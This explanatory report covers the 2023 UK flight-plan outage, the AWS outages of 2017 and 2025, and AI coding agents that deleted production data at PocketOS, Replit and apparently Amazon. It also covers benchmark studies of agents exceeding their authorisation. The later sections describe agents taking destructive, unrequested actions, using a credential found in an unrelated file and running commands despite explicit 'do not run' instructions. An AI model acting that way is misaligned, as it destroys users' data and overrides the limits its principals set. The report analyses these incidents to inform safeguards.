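### Sixty plans an hour

The seven terminals at Swanwick could handle about 60 plans an hour, or one every seven minutes at each terminal. To keep up with a load of 800 an hour at that speed, NATS would have needed more than 90 terminals. A single printer supplied the whole team with incoming messages, in a format that staff had to translate by hand. NATS's other control centre, at Prestwick in Scotland, also had terminals, but its staff were trained only to make minor changes to plans.

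The program was out of action for just under six hours. In that time it would normally have processed more than 4,000 plans, while the terminals could process about 350.

NATS had about two hours to fix the fault, although the controllers' system always holds the next four hours of flight data. Aircraft change speed, route and height, and some depart late, so the stored data become less accurate once the updates stop. NATS calculates that after two hours there are too many changes to enter by hand. Some of its staff had expected the stored data to last longer before flights were affected.

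Staff had to prioritise aircraft already in the air, so they spent most of their typing on updating those aircraft's data and little on new plans. NATS could reduce the load only by asking Eurocontrol to hold back departures, but this applied only to airports in Europe and neighbouring regions, so long-haul flights kept arriving. The limit on flights in UK airspace fell in three steps.

| In force from | Flights allowed per hour |
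|---|---|
| 11:00 | 360 |
| 12:30 | 60 |
| 13:00 | 30 |

The first limit was about three-quarters of expected demand. The last limit was half the terminals' nominal capacity, because updates for airborne flights took up so much of the team's time. Staff also found 365 flights they could safely exempt from the limits. About three-quarters of the day's planned flights operated.

The panel asked whether NATS should have a larger manual fallback. NATS replied that it would take about 200 extra staff, at £10.75 million a year, to provide 80% of the program's capacity during the seven busiest months. Over five years that comes to about £54 million, less than this one failure cost, so the price alone is a weak argument against the idea. A stronger argument is that the staff would rarely do the job for real, and NATS expected so much extra typing to introduce an unacceptable number of errors. The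 staff would also be useful only if this particular system failed. The panel accepted that a fallback on that scale was not justified, but recommended that NATS look for smaller improvements.

### Six hours to remove one message

The engineers first tried the usual remedy, a restart, but it could not work. The message switch keeps each plan in a queue until the program confirms that it has processed the plan. The program had shut down before confirming the Paris plan, so that plan stayed at the front of the queue. Every time the engineers reconnected the two systems, the switch sent the plan again and the program shut down again.

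The engineers had tried to hold back the incoming data by creating a "pause queue", but it caught only new messages and left the Paris plan where it was. They believed the switch was sending nothing, so they ruled out a single bad plan and looked for a more complicated fault.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 08:32 | Both systems shut down |
| 08:59 | Engineers on site try to restart the software |
| 09:06 | They phone the on-call specialist, who guides them remotely |
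| 10:12 | The specialist agrees to come in, because only a specialist may restart the hardware |
| 11:47 | The specialist arrives |
| 11:53 | NATS calls its design expert; hardware restarts begin and continue without success until 12:28 |
| 12:39 | The design expert contacts Frequentis Comsoft |
| 12:58 | Frequentis Comsoft has the bad message moved out of the way |
| 13:26 | The program processes test plans |
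| 14:27 | Automatic processing resumes |

After NATS had spent four hours without finding a solution, the manufacturer, Frequentis Comsoft, found one in 19 minutes. It had built both the switch and the flight-plan program and understood how they interacted. NATS's engineers knew each system separately and had no readily available diagram of the connections. Frequentis Comsoft told the panel that the engineers could not reasonably have found the cause without its help. The company has an interest in saying this because its own code was at fault, but the course of events supports its claim.

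Newswav (2024) carried a press report that blamed part of the delay on problems verifying the password of an engineer working remotely. According to NATS, the system could not verify a correct password because somebody had restarted it on a server without the password database, and remote working was not a factor. The password problem was one cause of a 26-minute delay, apparently between the manufacturer's fix and the first test plans.

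The specialist's journey caused a much longer delay, about an hour and a half, but the hardware restarts that required someone on site all failed. An earlier call to the manufacturer would probably have helped more. Automatic processing resumed 1 hour and 48 minutes after NATS called the manufacturer. If NATS had called at 09:06, when it phoned the specialist, the same interval would have ended at 10:54, just before the first limit took effect. This estimate is optimistic, because engineers had already ruled out several causes by the time of the actual call. NATS agrees that an earlier call would most likely have shortened the failure. Its staff had correctly followed the escalation procedure, one level at a time, and no single person was in charge of the whole incident.

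### Who bore the cost

The CAA estimates that the failure affected more than 700,000 passengers. About 300,000 had their flights cancelled, about 95,000 had delays of more than three hours, and at least 300,000 had shorter delays. The panel put the airlines' costs at about £65 million and the total cost at £75 million to £100 million. These figures are rough. Ryanair, for example, first estimated its costs at £15 million and later at £4.6 million.

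NATS lifted the last limits at 18:03, but aircraft and crews were in the wrong places, so some passengers did not get home until the end of the week. Airlines had cancelled flights without knowing when the limits would end. By 20:30 there was room for more traffic, but Gatwick expected four arrivals an hour instead of the usual 20 or so.

Earlier warning might have reduced the disruption. NATS did not tell Eurocontrol that it would need traffic limits until 10:43, more than two hours after the shutdown, and some airports learned of the problem from the news. NATS told the panel that warnings about faults that might soon be fixed could cause more disruption than they prevent. Airlines and airports strongly disagreed, and the panel recommended earlier notice.

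The failure put some passengers at risk, even though there were no flight safety events. Some had packed their medication in suitcases they could no longer reach. One disabled passenger, whose flight home from Portugal was cancelled the day after the failure, had still not fully recovered several months later. NATS acknowledges that limiting flights moves some of the risk from the air to the ground.

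NATS expected to pay a penalty of about £1.8 million, around 2% of the estimated total cost. The penalty is based on minutes of air traffic delay, which exclude cancelled flights. NATS therefore bears very little of the cost if it spends too little on a fallback. The panel recommended stronger financial incentives but did not recommend making NATS liable for all the losses, which would be out of proportion to its revenue.

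### Setting the plan aside

The program would have avoided most of this harm by setting the Paris plan aside and processing the next one. NATS and Frequentis Comsoft gave the panel three reasons why it shut down instead. First, the error stopped the program before it could finish the checks needed to release the plan for manual handling. Second, the program could not determine whether the problem affected one plan or many. Third, no message may be lost, because later messages amend earlier ones and make no sense without them.

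The first reason comes from how the designers had built the program, and the 2018 version shows that they could build it differently. The third is a real constraint, but the program could meet it by holding every later message about the flight with the original plan.

The second reason is the most serious. An impossible route may be the first sign that the program's map data are corrupt. The program may then produce a wrong but plausible route for the next plan, and nothing will stop it from reaching a controller. To limit this danger, the program could set aside one or two plans and shut down if a third fails within ten minutes. This would not catch wrong routes that look plausible, but neither did the actual design, which shut down only when it detected an error.

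Setting a plan aside would still be dangerous if everybody forgot about it, because the aircraft would arrive without flight data and a controller would have to enter its details while directing other traffic. But the program normally passes on a plan about four hours before the controller needs it, and a member of staff can enter one in about seven minutes. An alarm that kept sounding until somebody entered the plan would make an oversight unlikely.

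The shutdown exposed controllers to the same danger on a much larger scale, because with both systems down, any aircraft might have arrived without up-to-date data. NATS therefore had to limit traffic severely. Staff could have managed one missing plan, with four hours to enter it, more easily than thousands. Setting the plan aside would very probably have been safe, as long as the program alerted staff and shut down if the errors continued. The panel also concluded that the design should have isolated the plan, but did not specify how.

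Shutting down completely makes more sense when one error casts doubt on everything else the program produces, or when nobody has time to deal with the faulty item. Neither condition applied in August 2023, when the program received a single impossible route hours in advance.

### Repairs and recommendations

NATS first added a filter to the message switch to block flight plans with the same combination of features. On the night of 18 September 2023, three weeks after the failure, it corrected the program. Both measures address a known fault. In July 2024 the CAA said it would work with NATS to make sure the program could also keep running after unforeseen errors.

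The panel made 34 recommendations to NATS, the CAA, the government, airlines and airports. It asked NATS to review its fallback arrangements and its testing of suppliers' software, to match the availability of skilled engineers to the volume of traffic, and to explain which of its systems have backups with different software. The CAA's *Recommendations from the Independent Review of NERL's August 2023 Flight Planning System* (2025) listed 32 of the 34 as closed. NATS had changed its command structure for incidents and created the post of Traffic Volume Manager. The industry held its first joint rehearsal of a major failure in February 2025, although the report on a NATS breakdown in December 2014 had already criticised the lack of joint planning.

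The CAA's *Addendum* (2026), published in June, closed the last two recommendations, one of which was the review of fallback arrangements. The CAA counts a recommendation as closed once it has been carried out or is part of long-term plans. The new financial incentives for NATS, for example, depend on a review that will not end until 2028. The recommendation on fallback arrangements asked only for a review of policy, so its closure does not show that the two flight-plan systems now run different software.

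The only real test since then came on 30 July 2025, when NATS had another incident. The CAA's chief executive wrote that the company's response had prevented a repeat of the 2023 disruption, but that there was still room for improvement.

NATS plans to replace the flight-plan program and the older system behind it in 2030, 15 years later than an earlier target. The panel warned that by then the employees who know how to maintain the existing systems will have retired.

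## Deleted databases and cloud outages

The UK flight-plan program destroyed nothing when it shut down, so it could run again once someone removed the one message blocking it. Commands that delete data or switch off servers are harder to recover from. Engineers have typed such commands for decades, and AI agents now issue them too.

### A mistyped command in 2017

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, rents computers and storage to other companies. On the morning of 28 February 2017, its staff were investigating slowness in the billing system for S3, its storage service, in Northern Virginia. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon S3 Service Disruption*, an engineer following an established procedure entered a command to remove a few servers, but got one input wrong and removed more than intended.

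The extra servers supported two other systems, one that recorded where every file in the region was and one that found space for new files. Both lost so much capacity that they needed a full restart, which AWS had not done in its larger regions for many years. S3 had grown so much since then that the restart took longer than expected. Customers could not open their files for almost three hours or save new ones for more than four. For the first two hours, AWS could not update the status of individual services on its public status page because the page's control panel depended on S3.

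The engineer had the authority to enter the command and was using the right procedure. The slip was like a clerk entering 400 instead of 40, but the tool carried out the command at once, regardless of its size. AWS then changed the tool to remove servers more slowly and to refuse any removal that would take a system below its minimum capacity. Like the budget limits in the Beer Game, these guardrails work whether the command comes from a tired engineer or a program. Slower removal gives staff time to notice a mistake, and the capacity check works even if nobody notices it.

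### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS is a small company that makes software for car rental firms to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. On Friday 24 April 2026, it was using a coding agent for a routine task in its *staging environment*, where developers try out changes before putting them into the *production environment* that customers use. The agent was Cursor, a programming tool, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

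*An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by the company's founder, Crane, gives the fullest account of what happened next. The agent's login details did not match what the system expected, and it set out to fix this by deleting a *volume*, a storage area at PocketOS's cloud provider, Railway. This required an *API token*, a string of characters that a program presents in place of a password, and the agent found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token for adding and removing web addresses, but it also allowed every other operation, including deleting volumes.

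The agent sent Railway a single command to delete a volume, and Railway carried it out without asking for confirmation. The volume contained the production database, and Railway kept the volume's backups in the same place. Crane says the deletion took nine seconds.

On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect rental cars, but the rental firms had no record of these customers. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup, which got the software working again, but every reservation made since that backup was missing.

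The length of the outage is uncertain. Crane's "30+ hours" is the time up to when he wrote his post, and his customers were already working from the old backup by then. On 27 April, three days after the deletion, he announced that Railway had recovered the data. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) describes the recovery as apparently complete. Railway's own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, also says the customer has all its data back.

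The two accounts agree on the command but differ on how exposed the data were.

| Question | Crane | Abdelwahab |
|---|---|---|
| Could PocketOS have used a token with narrower access? | No, every token could do everything | Yes, but Railway did not make the choice obvious |
| Could PocketOS undo the deletion? | No | Not through the API, although Railway's dashboard allowed 48 hours |
| Did the deletion destroy the backups? | Yes, along with the volume | It made them look unavailable, and Railway also keeps copies elsewhere |

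Both are partly right about the tokens. Most of the narrower tokens on Railway's list restrict which projects or environments a program can reach, not what it can do there. A token confined to staging would have protected the production database, but Railway had no simple token that could change web addresses and nothing else. The recovery supports Abdelwahab's account of the backups, although he does not say which copy the data came from. The distinction made no difference to PocketOS's customers that Saturday, because more than 30 hours after the deletion Railway still could not tell Crane whether it could recover anything.

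Crane is the only source for much of the story, including the routine task, the mismatch, the origin of the token, the nine seconds and the agent's instructions. Railway could see the command and the token in its own systems, but it probably relied on Crane for its statement that nobody had told the agent to delete a database. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic. Crane also had reason to stress his suppliers' failings, because he had customers to reassure and had contacted lawyers.

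When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, had not checked, and had violated every principle it was given. This confession, as Crane calls it, is weak evidence of why the agent acted, because a language model composes such an explanation afterwards and has no record of its earlier calculations to consult. The rule that the agent quoted is more informative. It forbids destructive commands in git, a program that tracks versions of code, unless the user asks for them. The command to delete a storage volume is not a git command, so the rule did not strictly cover it, although any engineer would have understood the intention.

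### Replit and Kiro

In July 2025 a coding agent on Replit, a platform for building software with AI, reportedly deleted a live database during a *code freeze*, a period when nobody is supposed to change the software. Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, was trying out the agent. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) records that it deleted the database despite repeated instructions not to make changes. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, later called the incident "unacceptable" and said the data had been restored, according to eWeek's *Claude Wiped a Database in 9 Seconds After ‘Guessing Instead Of Verifying’*.

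In a post that *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) cites, Masad describes an agent "in development" that deleted data from the production database, so here too, work in a test environment reached live data. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, reports a third case from July 2026, in which Claude Opus 5 mistook a production environment for a test one. That developer recovered less, because the backups saved only part of the data.

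The facts of the Amazon case are in dispute. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises a Financial Times report on a 13-hour AWS outage in December 2025. According to the newspaper, engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes without oversight, and the outage began when the agent decided to delete and rebuild a system. Citing three employees, the Financial Times also linked an earlier outage to Amazon Q Developer, another of the company's AI tools.

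Amazon attributes the December outage to "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls". It says the failure affected only Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer contacted the company about it. Amazon calls the interruption brief but does not say how long it lasted. *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December* also reports Amazon's statement that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected".

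Amazon's denials of the second outage do not quite match. According to The Decoder, Amazon said in an earlier statement only that the incident had not affected a "customer facing AWS service". Its published reply later called the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false". Amazon knows more about its own systems than any newspaper, but it has a commercial interest in the matter because it sells Kiro.

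### The case against the permissions and the case against the agent

Amazon's explanation and Crane's complaints about Railway both support the conclusion that it hardly matters who sends a command if the permissions are too broad and the backups too close to the data. Railway's API treated the agent's request exactly as it would have treated one from a person or a script. Some readers of Crane's post said that he had given the agent too much access. "Didn't give it access, it found it," he replied, according to Information Age. The distinction makes little practical difference, because an agent that can read the files on a developer's machine can use any token stored in them.

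Others put the blame on the agent. A developer with a login problem in staging would probably not have searched other files for a token and then deleted a volume to see if that helped. Amazon says "the same issue could occur with any developer tool or manual action". Gizmodo agrees that a person could have made the same error, but points out that in this case Kiro made it. Amazon's published reply doesn't mention the decision to delete the system and start again, which the Financial Times found the most striking step.

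If permissions are the main cause, people with the same access should do similar damage about as often. The S3 outage shows that a person can bring down a major service with one command, but that engineer mistyped an intended command, whereas the command at PocketOS was typed correctly and nobody wanted it run. People and scripts had also been using Railway's API for years, so if broad tokens were the whole explanation, some of them should have wiped production volumes too. Abdelwahab mentions no such case, though Railway would have little reason to publicise one.

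If the agent is the main cause, one would expect agents to take destructive steps that nobody requested more often than people do, and to sometimes violate written prohibitions. The Replit deletion fits this prediction. So does a December 2025 case that Crane cites, in which a user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING" and Cursor's agent acknowledged the instruction, then ran more commands. A member of Cursor's team attributed this to a bug in the mode meant to restrict the agent, so the fault may have been in the program around the language model, not in the model itself.

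Abdelwahab agrees with much of the criticism of the agent, even though his company changed its permissions. He writes that a person running a command knows why they are running it and understands that production is not staging. He adds that after a mistake, a person stops and asks for help, while an agent tends to carry on and sometimes makes things worse. Railway has both human and agent users and can compare them, but Abdelwahab gives no figures.

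The repairs do not settle the argument. Railway and Amazon both tightened their controls, which reduces the damage whoever is at fault.

The two explanations are compatible because they concern different quantities. Let *d* be the chance, per task, that a person or an agent sends a destructive command that nobody wanted, *g* the share of those commands that the system carries out, and *r* the share of the resulting deletions that nobody can reverse. The chance of a permanent loss per task is then

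*d* × *g* × *r*

Criticism of the permissions concerns *g* and *r*, while criticism of the agent concerns *d*. Suppose a person sends such a command once in 100,000 tasks and an agent once in 10,000. With no guardrails and no way to undo a deletion, *g* and *r* are both 1, and the agent destroys data ten times as often per task as the person. If an undo function reverses 95% of deletions, the agent causes a permanent loss once in 200,000 tasks, half as often as the person did without the function. But if the agent also does 20 times as many tasks, it causes ten times as many permanent losses in total as the person did without the function.

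At PocketOS, changing either would have been enough. A token limited to staging would have blocked the command, and an agent that stopped to ask would not have sent it. One advantage of starting with *g* and *r* is that a company can change them now and test the result. It has much less control over *d*, which may change with the next version of the model.

### Time to stop a mistake

Nobody can step in within nine seconds, even while watching the screen. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* describes another case, in which Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code allegedly deleted about 470 files a second.

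A command typed by a person can delete files as fast as one issued by the agent. The agent's speed probably matters more before the deletion, because a developer would have needed several minutes to find a token and look up the right command, and in that time might have reconsidered or mentioned it to a colleague.

Requiring a person's approval restores some of this time, provided that the agent cannot give the approval itself. Crane suggests that users should have to type the volume's name or confirm by text message. An agent can type a name, so only the text message would have helped. Even text messages would stop helping if 50 arrived each day, since people who approve one harmless request after another stop reading them. Amazon now requires a second person's review before anyone gets access to production systems, which limits the checking to places where mistakes do the most damage.

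A delay is simpler because it does not depend on anybody's judgement at the time. Railway now holds every deletion for 48 hours, whether it comes through the dashboard or the API, and also delays deleting the backups. Abdelwahab sums up the approach as "make the destructive thing slow, make the recoverable thing fast". With this delay, PocketOS could have reversed the deletion on Friday afternoon, before any rental customer arrived. The delay would not help if nobody noticed the loss until the following week, or if an agent filled a database with wrong prices instead of deleting it. For those cases a company still needs older backups that the same token cannot reach.

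Crane also argues that instructions to an agent are "advisory, not enforcing", and that limits should be built into the systems that carry out the agent's commands. The order limit in Claudius's office shop was advisory too.

### An outage without an agent

AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the AWS outage of 19 and 20 October 2025 to conventional automation (programs that follow fixed rules), not to an AI agent or a mistyped command. Many other AWS services depend on DynamoDB, a database service. Programs find it through the domain name system (DNS), which translates names into numerical addresses. DynamoDB has hundreds of thousands of DNS entries, which change whenever AWS adds a server or one breaks down, so updating them by hand would be hard.

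One program, the Planner, regularly produces a new list of addresses. Three copies of a second program, the Enactor, apply the lists independently, so the service can continue if one copy fails. On the night of 19 October, the copies interfered with each other in four steps.

1. The first Enactor checked that its list was newer than the one in use and started work, but ran into unusually long delays.
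2. The Planner meanwhile produced many newer lists, and the second Enactor put one of them into effect.
3. The first Enactor, whose check was now out of date, replaced the new list for DynamoDB's main address with its old one.
4. The second Enactor cleaned up by deleting lists that were many versions old, including the one that the first had just put into use.

The main address no longer led to any server, and none of the Enactors could repair the system. The fault was a *race condition*, which occurs only when independent processes act in a particular order. The extra copies at AWS made the conflict possible, whereas NATS's identical backup had only failed to help. A final check that the list was not in use would have prevented its deletion, as a confirmation step might have done at PocketOS.

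AWS's engineers then had to restore service by hand.

| Pacific time | Event |
|---|---|
| 23:48 | DynamoDB's main address stops working |
| 00:38 | Engineers identify the directory as the source |
| 01:15 | Temporary fixes bring back internal tools that the engineers need for the repair |
| 02:25 | Engineers finish restoring the directory entries |
| 04:14 | Engineers limit new requests and begin restarting parts of the system that manages AWS's servers |
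| 09:36 | Engineers switch off an automatic function that is taking healthy equipment out of service |
| 14:20 | The main disruption ends |

The original fault took 2 hours and 37 minutes to repair, but the disruption lasted almost 12 hours more. During the fault, the system that manages AWS's servers lost its connections to many of them. It then tried to renew these connections, but there were so many that the attempts timed out before they could finish and were queued again. AWS had no procedure for this situation, and its engineers tried several remedies before finding that they could clear the queues by holding back new work and restarting selected machines.

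A separate health-check program then tested new servers before their network connections were ready. It marked them as failed and removed working equipment, so customers lost usable capacity. The engineers stopped this by turning off the automatic response, and turned it back on at 14:09.

The fallback worked, but the engineers had to improvise under the conditions Bainbridge had described, with an unfamiliar failure and some of their own tools unavailable. AWS's support centre switched to another region as planned, but faulty account data then locked legitimate users out of support for almost three hours.

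Afterwards AWS switched off the Planner and the Enactors worldwide until it could correct the fault. It also announced a limit on how much capacity the automatic health checks can remove from a load balancer, a system that spreads traffic across servers. AWS had built a similar limit into the engineers' tool in 2017, after a person's typing error took too much equipment out of service too quickly. The same kind of safeguard suited both cases because a program's error had the same effect eight years later.

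The October outage lasted more than three times as long as the one in 2017, but that does not show that the automation was worse than the engineers it replaced. The programs had updated the directory constantly until then, and AWS does not say how many errors people would have made in the same number of updates.

### Damage per task

*The Agent Incident Registry* contains 487 records of events disclosed between 2022 and 2026, but incidents alone cannot show whether agents or people err more. Some of the records describe attacks that researchers only demonstrated, with no documented harm to customers, such as an email that could make Microsoft's Copilot assistant leak data. Even a list of real losses would not give an error rate without the number of tasks that agents carried out. For example, 487 losses in a million tasks would be about one in 2,000, but in a billion tasks they would be about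 one in two million. News coverage also biases the comparison, because the press still reports it when an agent deletes a company's database, but companies usually don't disclose it when an engineer does the same.

Tests do have a known number of tasks. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) measures how often agents exceed the user's authorisation on harmless tasks that don't require it. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) summarises results from about 7,500 runs across 500 scenarios. Claude Code and other agents that work with few interruptions took unrequested actions much more often than OpenHands, which asks before it continues.

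The wording of the task also made a large difference. Claude Code overstepped in 0.0% of runs when the instructions stated what it was allowed to do, and in 17.1% when they didn't. This supports part of the case against the agent, because Claude Code seems to have relied on the explicit statement instead of working out the limits from the task. It also suggests that clear instructions help more than one would expect from the Replit deletion. The higher figure is probably closer to everyday use, since people rarely list everything an agent must not touch. But it doesn't measure how often the agent causes damage, because an unrequested action can be far less serious than deleting a database.

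*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) tests agents on vague instructions for running software systems. It distinguishes two types of error that a count of completed tasks would miss. An agent may delete the wrong item within its permitted area, or it may go outside that area or use a broader command than it needs. The deletion at PocketOS was the second type, because the agent was working in staging and destroyed production data. The test also records when an agent asks a question, which may be the best response in an unclear case.

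*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites a much higher figure from an experiment with 6,560 runs. In 66.22% of them, the agent completed its task but did something that the researchers had defined in advance as unsafe. Checking only whether the task was complete would not have revealed these unsafe actions. The guide warns that the percentage is not the rate of incidents in real use.

None of these figures has a matching figure for people. Amazon told reporters that it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. It employs many engineers who use such tools, so it could check, but its published reply contains no numbers. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* also lists an analysis by Tang and colleagues of 20,574 real sessions between developers and coding agents. Records like these could be used to calculate an error rate for agents. A fair comparison would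 need the same records for developers working without agents, on similar tasks and with the same permissions. It would also need to count near misses, because most unwanted deletions never become incidents when a 48-hour undo is in place.
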